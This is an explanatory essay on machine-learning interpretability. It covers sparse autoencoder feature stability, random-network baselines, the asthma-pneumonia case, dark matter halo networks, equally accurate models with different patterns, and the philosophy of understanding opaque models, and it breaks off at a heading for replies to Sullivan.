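A feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A narrow feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, which researchers call absorption. Suppose one direction, (1, 0), stands for words that start with L, and another, (0, 1), stands for the word "lion". The activations for "lion" are then (1, 1), and using both features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, where the penalty is λ times the total feature strength. If the autoencoder tilts the "lion" direction to (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can rebuild the activations with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty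 to 1.41λ. The "starts with L" feature still activates for other L words but not for "lion", so its name is now wrong. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for features related in this way, more absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect. The sparsity term is meant to produce features that people can name, but it can also make those names unreliable.

Features can also change when researchers repeat the training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and paired up the features of the resulting autoencoders. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. Only 30% of features were shared for an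 autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs of the smaller autoencoder, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the second run responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide a network's activations rather than a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

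Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to have more trivial descriptions, 39% of which mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

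The unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions changed. Similarly, size and brightness describe the same information as their two blends. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. The test shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, although the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

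More training makes features more stable, but the unstable share in GPT-2 levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Researchers who stop training once reconstruction looks good may therefore be naming features that would mostly differ with more data.

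Another option is to change the autoencoder's design. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, while a version that keeps the 64 strongest features reproduced 89%.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful check on methods meant to find learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies with randomised weights, and on the same models as they were before training. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which words activated the feature.

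In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The method did fail, as it should, on a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random code. This suggests that the scores overlapped because a random network still responds consistently to the word "tasks". An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word, and another model can describe it correctly, even though the feature did not come from training the language model.

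Some descriptions also suggested more understanding than the network had. In an untrained network, the strongest examples for one feature all contained the word "trainers", but it referred to tennis coaches, medical practice equipment and sports shoes. The description began by saying that the feature represented nouns for people who train others, which fits only the coaches.

Heap and colleagues allow that sparse autoencoders may learn something from trained networks. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words, a difference the average score didn't show.

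Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. They either kept the encoder or decoder directions at random values or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using features to edit facts in the model's answers.

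These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the version that generally came closest to full training was the one with limited movement, whose directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points. This allows a learned component of 0.6 in any other direction, which is large when two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the decoder directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But the fixed version matched full training at detecting concepts in one setting, with a score of 0.70, so that test seems to be a poor measure of what an autoencoder has learned.

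Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data provide stronger evidence because the true features were known. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features while reproducing about 71% of the variation, and the best recovered 43%. The designs found mainly the most common features. In an easier test where all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200. The team describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

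### Evidence that features reflect learning

Researchers have since found measurements that separate trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many descriptions still scored well. Checking whether a feature reappears in a second run can therefore catch errors that a description score misses.

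Another approach is to study how features affect each other. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input to a block of a language model and another on its output. They penalised the connections between the two sets of features so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features. They measured a connection by how much a small change in an input feature altered an output feature. Trained networks allowed much sparser connections than random ones, with only a slight loss in reconstruction. This suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the network learned, but the researchers, three of whom had also worked on the random-network study, call the comparison preliminary. The method also covers only one block at a time.

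These results bear on a disagreement about what a feature is. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists must posit and discover because they can't see them directly. They also conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well, and argue that reverse-engineering networks is intractable unless this holds. Paulo and Belrose instead see features as useful categories that researchers could have drawn differently. The GPT-2 results partly support both views. About half the features recur in nearly every run, as one would expect if they exist to be discovered, but where features are unstable, several sets of directions describe the activations about equally well.

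## Interpretation: checking learned patterns against domain knowledge

A model can be wrong about the world even when it uses a feature that recurs in every training run and has an accurate description. To find such errors, researchers have to compare what the model has learned with what people already know about its subject. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Researchers may suspect that a model has learned a particular concept and want to verify it, which is usually easy, or they may have no candidate in mind and hope to discover what the model has learned.

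The procedure is roughly the same in both cases. Researchers extract a pattern from the model, such as the 4 points that the clinic's flu score adds for vaccination. They test whether the pattern is stable and whether their description of it is faithful to the model. Then they compare the pattern with what theory or practice predicts, here that vaccination should lower the risk. Finally, they decide what to do, such as change the model, collect more data or question the theory.

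### Errors in the model and errors in its description

Murdoch and colleagues point out that an interpretation can go wrong in two places. The model may approximate the relationships in the data poorly (low predictive accuracy), or the description may be unfaithful to the model (low descriptive accuracy). In addition to both kinds of accuracy, they require relevancy to a particular audience.

The two kinds of error can cancel each other out. Suppose vaccination lowers a person's risk by 2 points, but the clinic replaces its score with a neural network that adds 4 points for it. An analyst then explains the network with a badly configured post hoc method and concludes that it subtracts 2 points. Doctors see that this matches what they know about vaccines, so the clinic keeps using the faulty network. Researchers should therefore test whether an explanation is faithful to the model before they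 compare it with domain knowledge. They can skip that test with a small additive model, because the curves they look at are the ones the model uses.

Stability needs a separate test. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes after small, reasonable changes to the data or the model. If the weight for vaccination is 4 with all the clinic's records but −1, 6 and 2 in three refits that each leave out a different tenth of the patients, there is no settled pattern to explain. Average accuracy can also be misleading, since a model might fit most patients well and one group badly.

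A model with low predictive accuracy may still provide useful hints, but Murdoch and colleagues say that checking them by other means, such as a new experiment, is then especially important. Highly accurate models need such checks too because, as with the orange basketballs, testing on data from the same source won't expose a flaw in the data. Murdoch and colleagues mention mismatches between the records and the population of interest under data collection, but the records could count as a third place where error enters, between the world and the question. Flawed records caused the problem in the best-known case of a model failing a check against medical knowledge.

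### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital bed. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

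*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning system that learned from patient records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule correctly described the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

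The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

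Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, the same split as the original project. Their preferred model was a generalized additive model with 46 curves for single features and 10 terms for pairs of features.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
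| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees added in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the additive model lost little or no accuracy. The researchers refitted the model 100 times on random samples of the patients and plotted how much each curve varied.

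The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues say an expert can repair this by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model adds up its terms on a scale where each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure) and a patient's other features put the risk at 10.9%. The model estimates this patient's risk at 8.3%, and setting the term to zero raises the estimate to 10.9%. That is still too low if asthma patients are in much greater danger without intensive care. Experts have to choose the size of a redrawn term, because the records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to estimate how much greater the danger is.

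A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the test patients, because the hospitals had treated them in the same way as the training patients, but in this case medical knowledge takes priority over the test score.

The explanation about intensive care is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't test it in their paper. One way to test it would be to look at death rates in hospitals that did not routinely send asthma patients to intensive care. If the explanation is right, asthma patients in those hospitals should not have had unusually low death rates.

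Inspecting every term also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before removing the terms. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered zero for every rate between 40 and 120, treating them all as normal.

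Other patterns agreed with medical knowledge. For example, the risk was higher for patients with more than 30 units of urea nitrogen in their blood, a level that can indicate kidney damage or heart failure.

Some details were hard to judge. The curve for age jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86. The first jump varied little when Caruana and colleagues refitted the model, and they suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. The second was less certain. Doctors might have treated very old patients differently, or the jump might have been chance. The researchers say they can't tell which of these details reflect real causes and which come from overfitting or from other variables, including unmeasured ones. They conclude that reading the model raises questions that only further analysis can answer.

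### Dark matter halos

Doctors spotted the asthma pattern because it contradicted what they already knew. In the next case, researchers used known physics to work out what a network's unnamed variables stood for.

A dark matter halo is a huge clump of invisible matter that surrounds a galaxy. Its density profile gives the average density at each distance r from the centre. Astronomers usually describe it with a formula by Navarro, Frenk and White (NFW):

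ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²]

The parameter ρₛ sets the overall density and rₛ sets the distance at which the curve becomes steeper. Doubling the distance halves the density well inside rₛ and cuts it to an eighth well outside rₛ. The formula fits simulated halos of many sizes, but physicists do not agree on why halos have this shape. It fits poorly beyond the halo's boundary, which astronomers often define as the radius within which the average density is 200 times that of matter in the universe as a whole.

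Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, trained networks to predict a halo's density profile from a three-dimensional map of the matter around it. They took about 6,000 halos from each of four simulations, using three for training and the fourth for testing. The first half of the network compresses the map, a cube with 131 cells along each side, into a few latent variables. The second half receives only those variables and a distance r, and returns the density at r. The latent variables must therefore contain everything the network uses to tell one halo's profile from another's.

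Training reduced the prediction error plus a penalty that pushed the latent variables to be independent. The researchers increased the weight of this penalty only after the predictions had stopped improving. They also varied the number of latent variables. For profiles up to the halo's boundary, one variable was not enough, two did about as well as the NFW formula, and further variables made no significant difference. A second network, which predicted profiles out to twice that radius, needed three variables, and a fourth barely improved its predictions.

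Lucie-Smith and colleagues changed the three variables one at a time to see how the predicted profile responded. One moved the whole profile up or down, another changed its shape inside the boundary, and the third changed its shape outside. This tests faithfulness because it shows directly how the network's output depends on each variable, but it doesn't explain why real or simulated halos differ in these ways.

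For that, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

MI(x, y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] dx dy

Here p(x, y) is the probability density of x and y together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate densities. If x and y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y) everywhere, so the logarithm and the total are both zero. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

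For quantities with only a few possible values, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose a latent variable is either high or low, and each of 100 halos formed either early or late.

| | Formed early | Formed late |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 10 | 40 |

If there were no connection, each cell would contain 25 halos. The mutual information is 2 × 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25), or about 0.19 nats. It would be 0.69 nats if every high halo had formed early and every low one late. Unlike ordinary correlation, mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y is its square, the correlation is zero but the mutual information is 0.64 nats.

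In *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2024) applied this measure to the halos' histories. They trained the networks only on the simulated universe in its present state. Separately, they traced each halo back through 91 saved stages of the simulation to see when it gained its mass.

| What the latent variable changes | What it shares information with |
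|---|---|
| Overall density | The halo's present mass |
| Shape inside the boundary | Early growth, and the rate of growth later on |
| Shape outside the boundary | The rate of growth over the past 5 billion years or so |

The variable for overall density shared 2.07 nats of information with the halo's mass, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.99 if the two followed a joint normal distribution. The link between a halo's inner shape and its early growth was also known. Earlier work had connected recent growth with the distance at which infalling matter turns back after its first pass through the halo. The network went further by describing the shape of the outer region with one variable, where astronomers had needed formulas with many parameters. The period of 5 billion years also makes physical sense, because matter takes about that long to cross a halo.

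One complication was that the variable for inner shape shared information with the density at two distances, about a tenth and nine-tenths of the way to the boundary. Lucie-Smith and colleagues proposed that early growth sets the density near the centre and later growth sets it near the edge. They checked this against the simulated densities, without using the latent variable. The density near the centre shared information with early growth and had little connection with the rate of growth, while the reverse was true near the edge. Because the proposal could have failed this test, passing it makes the proposal more convincing than an explanation that only sounds reasonable.

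The evidence that the variables are stable is more limited. Two networks trained on different ranges and somewhat different sets of halos found similar variables for the inner shape. The researchers also checked that the 2022 results did not depend on a setting they chose for estimating the probabilities.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show by itself that growth shapes the profile. The growth came first, which partly supports that interpretation, but conditions in the early universe could have influenced both. All the halos came from simulations with only dark matter. Lucie-Smith and colleagues expect ordinary matter to change mainly the inner profile and to require at most one more variable, but they left this for future work.

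### What a mismatch can mean

A pattern that contradicts theory does not come with a label that says which of the two is wrong. Gambhir and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. Suppose a physicist who knows only Newton's theory of gravity runs symbolic regression on measurements of objects that attract each other. Newton's formula for their potential energy is −GMm/r, but the program returns an extra term:

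V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The physicist could blame the method. Symbolic regression balances a formula's fit against its simplicity, and if it gives simplicity too little weight, it may add terms that fit only noise in the measurements. The physicist could also take the formula's strange form as a reason to trust this particular model less. Or the formula could be right and Newton's theory incomplete. Gambhir and colleagues say that scientists face the same choice after any surprising result, whether or not a machine produced it.

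The physicist can test the possible answers instead of choosing the most appealing one. The ratio of the new term to Newton's is α/(GMm r²), so if the new term is 1% of Newton's at some distance, it should be 4% at half that distance and 0.25% at twice that distance. New measurements of closer objects would be a good test, because noise would not be expected to follow this rule. Refitting with a stronger preference for simplicity would help to test the method. The extra term could be a real discovery, since Einstein's theory in effect adds a term in 1/r³ for an orbiting planet, which accounts for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain.

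The asthma case doesn't fit any of these three readings. The learning method worked, the model matched the records, and the doctors were right that asthma is dangerous. But the records showed how often patients died after treatment, while hospitals wanted to know how likely they were to die without it. Someone has to know how the data came about to recognise this kind of mismatch. None of the 46 features recorded who had gone to intensive care, so studying the model alone could not have revealed the explanation.

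### Why agreement can be weak evidence

People tend to be less wary of a model when its patterns match their expectations. Suppose Shapley values show that a model relies mainly on the inputs that experts consider important. According to Gambhir and colleagues, this confirms only that the model is consistent with what the experts already believed, not that it is correct. The experts may be wrong, or the model may use the right inputs badly.

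Agreement with domain knowledge is stronger evidence that a model is sound when flawed models are less likely to agree too. Nearly all models of pneumonia deaths, including flawed ones, will show that risk rises with age. Suppose half of a laboratory's models are sound, and 95% of the sound models and 90% of the flawed ones show this pattern. Finding it in a new model then raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 51%. If only 10% of flawed models showed the pattern, the probability would rise to 90%. The results for dark matter halos are closer to the second case. The networks had no access to the halos' histories, so a variable that captured nothing real would be unlikely to share information with a particular period of growth.

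Another difficulty is that experts can often explain a pattern whatever its direction. Caruana and colleagues found that cancer raised the risk of dying from pneumonia, and gave medical reasons for this. They also found that chronic lung disease lowered the risk, and suggested that these patients get better care. If the results had been reversed, someone could have argued that cancer patients get better care and that damaged lungs make pneumonia worse. Any of these explanations may be correct, but being easy to produce is not evidence for them.

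People also look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. A doctor will investigate if a model shows asthma lowering the predicted risk, but may not notice if a blood test result raises it by twice the correct amount, because the direction is right. If experts delete every surprising pattern and accept every familiar one, they can't learn anything new from the finished model.

Gambhir and colleagues therefore want researchers to write an "intervention plan" before they look at an interpretation. Researchers should state in the plan what result would make them trust the model more or less, when a surprising result would count as a bug or a discovery, and what would make them change or discard the model. The plan should also cover unsurprising results, since a faulty model can produce these too. If no possible result would change what anyone does, Gambhir and colleagues suggest asking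 whether the interpretation is needed at all. They compare the plan to a blinded experiment, in which physicists decide how to analyse their data before they see the answer, because otherwise they might search for errors only until the answer looks right.

For the flu score, the doctors could write down in advance that vaccination should lower the risk. They could agree that if the vaccination weight is positive in at least 95 of 100 refitted models, the clinic will stop using the score until someone checks for missing information about immune deficiency. They could also agree not to treat the result as a discovery about vaccines unless a separate study finds the same thing.

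A plan like this suits verification better than discovery. Nobody examining the pneumonia records would have planned for all heart rates between 40 and 120 to be missing. Researchers can still agree beforehand on a general policy for surprises, such as testing each one on new data before removing or publishing it.

### Equally accurate models with different patterns

The procedure so far assumes that there is one pattern to check, but often several models predict about equally well and contain different patterns. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) explains that one additive model may use a few features with complicated curves while another uses more features with simpler curves. One model may also need terms for pairs of features while another does equally well without them.

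Chang, Caruana and colleagues compared ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. Four of the methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. Two of the four build their curves from small trees, which lets a curve change abruptly. Splines produce smooth curves, and the fused lasso tends to produce flat stretches with few steps. These tendencies, called inductive biases, affected what the models appeared to show. In the Florida data on reoffending, the fused lasso and spline models had nearly equal AUCs (0.742 and 0.743), but a defendant's length of stay appeared to have no effect on risk in the first, while risk rose strongly with it in the second.

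Records from intensive care produced a similar disagreement. In the tree-based models, the risk of death generally rose with systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. The smoother models missed these dips. Chang and colleagues thought treatment probably caused them, because doctors use the same three values as thresholds for more aggressive care. If so, the dips are a milder version of the asthma pattern.

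A test with simulated outcomes makes that explanation less certain. The researchers kept the patients' real features but generated new outcomes from a model whose curves they knew. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models showed a drop at 175 and abrupt jumps at 225. At least some of the pattern in the real records may therefore have come from the method. A doctor who knew about the treatment thresholds would have had a convincing explanation for the pattern even if the method had produced it.

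Chang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues had used. They generated outcomes from five known models, refitted each method and measured how far its curves were from the true ones. The recovery score runs from 0 for the worst of eight methods to 100 for the best, and the table shows each method's lowest score across the five tests.

| Method | AUC on real outcomes | Recovery of known curves |
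|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| XGBoost with one-step trees | 0.850 | 60.2 |
| Fused lasso | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 3.6 |

Readers could not tell from the AUCs that splines could do so badly at recovering the curves. The gap was smaller on average over the six datasets in this test, where splines scored 35.1 and the Explainable Boosting Machine 38.1. The scores are also relative, so a low one means only that the other methods did better. Even so, the result is a concern for the many studies in medicine, ecology and other fields that have used additive models to discover patterns. Chang and colleagues say that most of these studies tried only one method, typically splines, and ask whether another would have led to different conclusions.

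Refitting one method on random samples of the data, as Caruana and colleagues did, will not expose this problem. A method that tends to produce abrupt steps will probably produce them in every sample, so the curve can look stable even if the steps are not real. Murdoch and colleagues' advice to vary the model as well as the data is therefore important. A researcher who finds a striking pattern should at least check whether it also appears with a different method.

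Noise is one reason so many models can fit equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noisy problems tend to have a large set of good models, and that a large enough set will include some simple ones, as long as simple models can approximate the complex ones well. This is encouraging for people who want readable models, but it also suggests that they are most likely to find an accurate one on problems where many other models fit just as well and may support different interpretations.

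The choice among equally good models can affect predictions as well as explanations. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) studied models that forecast a series of future values. On one dataset, 88 of the 2,080 trained models had validation errors between 1.05 and 1.10, close enough to the best to count as equally good. Models in such a group can still forecast different paths, so a user's forecast depends partly on which one the developer happened to select.

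Another response is to interpret the whole set of good models instead of one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to approximate the set of all near-optimal additive models that use only a few features. Experts can then check how much a feature matters across these models or whether a sudden jump in a curve persists. A jump that appears in every good model can't be due to which one was chosen, though it may still reflect how hospitals treated patients or recorded their data.

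Experts can also use the set to find a model that meets their requirements, for example one in which risk never falls as a certain feature rises. This is a sensible way to choose among models that fit equally well, but the domain knowledge used to make the choice can no longer serve as a check on the model. If experts select a model because its curve for length of stay matches their expectations, they cannot cite that curve as evidence that the expectations were right.

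## Whether a model can have one property without the other

The clinic's flu score is easy to read but wrong about vaccines, so a model can be readable without being correct. It is less clear whether people can check an unreadable model against domain knowledge. Gambhir and colleagues think people must first understand at least part of the model. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as understanding.

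### Structure and scientific content

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They define explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject.

Their "interpretability" includes readability, but it also covers a rough knowledge of how outputs respond to inputs, which people can get by running a model they can't read. It even depends on whether the developers released the code and described the training. Interpretation here means stating a pattern, which falls under their "interpretability", and checking it against domain knowledge, which falls under their "explainability".

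Giving a model's parts familiar names is harder to classify as interpretability or explainability. The physicists count calling G "the strength of gravity" as part of interpretability, but they also list semantics as a keyword for explainability. Both choices make sense, because anyone can see from Newton's formula that a larger G means a stronger force, whereas recognising a network's latent variable as the mass of a halo takes some astronomy.

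A model can be interpretable in their sense and still be wrong. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation would be equally interpretable if G were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. A student could calculate the force between two one-kilogram weights a metre apart just as easily, but the answer would be 1 newton, about 15 billion times the real force.

### Four combinations

The two properties give four combinations, one of which Gambhir and colleagues believe is empty.

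| | Connected to domain knowledge | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure understood** | Newton's law of gravity | Formulas for the density of dark matter halos |
| **Structure not understood** | None | Proprietary language models |

The halo formulas, such as the NFW formula, are empirical. A person can work out by hand that the NFW density is ρₛ/4 at the distance rₛ and ρₛ/18 at twice that distance, but physicists can't explain why halos follow the formula.

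The formula lacks a derivation from deeper principles, but it has not failed a check against domain knowledge, so "explainable" can mean more than agreement with what people already know. Whether a model is explainable also depends on the question being asked about it. The physicists give the Standard Model of particle physics as a leading example of an explainable model, yet note that nobody can explain where its parameters come from.

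The simulations that produce the halos have nearly the opposite properties. Every part has a meaning, such as a particle's position or mass, and the rules come from Newton's theory of gravity. But a million particles form about 500 billion pairs, and at two seconds per pair, a person would need about 32,000 years to work out the forces at a single moment. The simulation is therefore decomposable but not simulatable, and physicists can know its rules without knowing why halos end up with the shape they do.

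A look-up table is a more extreme case of a readable model with nothing to interpret. Suppose a clinic's model is a list of 5,000 past patients and what happened to each. A nurse can find any row and understand every entry, but the list makes no prediction for a new patient and gives doctors no pattern to check. Gambhir and colleagues use a look-up table as their example of a maximally unexplainable model.

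### Explaining a model that nobody can read

Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because people must identify a component or behaviour of the model before they can relate it to domain knowledge. This is partly true by definition, since they define explainability as something people do with a model they have already interpreted. The claim is informative only if they specify how much people must understand first.

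A good test case is the fast surrogate, a model that imitates a slower one, often a simulation based on known physics. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a normalizing flow, a network that turns simple random numbers into realistic samples. Its workings are opaque, but physicists can vary the noise, try extreme inputs and learn where it fails. Gambhir and colleagues count these tests as partial interpretation, and they say that a surrogate gets much of its explanation from the original model.

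Suppose a laboratory trains a network to imitate a simulation of a pendulum's small swings, for lengths between 10 centimetres and 2 metres. Theory gives the time for a full swing as

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum four times as long should therefore take twice as long to swing. The laboratory enters 25 centimetres and gets 1.0 seconds, then enters 1 metre and gets 2.0 seconds. After many such tests, physicists can state the pattern in the outputs, derive it from the laws of motion and say for which lengths they trust the network. They still know nothing about its weights.

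People seem to have explained the pendulum network without reading it. The claim that explanation requires interpretation holds only because testing the network's behaviour counts as interpreting it. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish functional interpretation, which concerns how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, from mechanistic interpretation, which concerns the operations that produce those outputs. Explanation requires some functional interpretation, because people can't compare a model with theory without knowing something about what it does. But the pendulum network shows that explanation doesn't require a mechanistic interpretation or a readable model.

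Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The pendulum formula is behaviourally faithful for the lengths the laboratory tried, but it might not be explanatorily faithful, because the network may have no step that corresponds to taking a square root.

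The difference matters when the surrogate makes a mistake. If the network returned 9 seconds for a 50-metre pendulum, where theory gives about 14, the laws of motion would show that the answer was wrong but not why the network gave it. The original model can explain the surrogate's correct outputs, but explaining its errors requires studying the surrogate or its training.

Gambhir and colleagues apply their standard inconsistently. They classify common proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because users have no access to them. But users can question these models and study their answers, much as physicists probe a flow. If probing makes the flow partly interpretable, it should also make the models partly interpretable, even though their answers are harder to compare with an established theory.

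AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, also fits their category of "neither" poorly. Parts of a protein that touch tend to have correlated histories of mutation, and AlphaFold's designers built this fact into the system. The physicists use this fact to explain AlphaFold's predictions, and reply that anyone who discusses the mechanism has already interpreted some of the system's structure. Their reply is fair, but people know about this part of AlphaFold because its designers put it there. It explains why the system can use mutations to predict shapes, but not what the trained weights do with a particular protein's mutations.

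The physicists also conjecture that any model with scientific or predictive value must be partly explainable or interpretable. If being able to test a model's inputs and outputs is enough to make it partly interpretable, this conjecture is very hard to refute, because people have to test a model this way to discover that it predicts well.

### Weak evidence and opaque models

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) separates understanding how a model works from using it to understand something in the world. She thinks opacity usually limits only our understanding of the model. The main obstacle to understanding the world through it, in her view, is link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

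Her example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of resident live on a grid, and residents move if more than 70% of their neighbours are of the other kind. So a resident with eight neighbours stays if five are different and moves if six are. After enough moves, the grid is segregated, although no resident needs a majority of their own kind to stay. Schelling could run the model with coins on a checkerboard.

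The model is fully readable, but it didn't explain why any real city was segregated. It showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Researchers found limited evidence only years later that such preferences affect where people move. If institutional discrimination had turned out to be the whole cause, the model would have been just as easy to follow but wouldn't have explained segregation in any real city.

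Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Evidence linking it to the world | What it helps people understand |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma from photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer | Why a doctor should investigate a particular mole |
| Predicts 78 medical conditions from patient records | Mixed: it may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests | Which correlations deserve further study |
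| Predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak: it uses grooming and photographic conventions | Very little about the origins of sexual orientation |

The third network was good at telling gay people from straight people, scoring 91% for men and 83% for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. Sullivan replies that grooming has nothing to do with those hormones, and that other evidence counts against the theory.

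The comparison is good evidence that link uncertainty matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because opacity is the same in all three cases. To argue that opacity doesn't matter, Sullivan relies on examples in which details of a program make no difference. A climate model may need to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and scientists don't have to know which of two standard methods the computer uses. But they know exactly what a factorial is, whereas nobody has an equally short and complete description of what the melanoma network computes.

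The two obstacles are also connected. People could object to the third network because they knew a fact about the model, that it used grooming. Sullivan partly accepts this. She says that people understand very little if they know only a model's inputs and outputs, and that saliency maps can reveal a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Restating her view later, she says that the high-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details. Her position is therefore close to the weaker version of the physicists' claim, that people need some functional knowledge but not a readable model.

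### Replies to Sullivan

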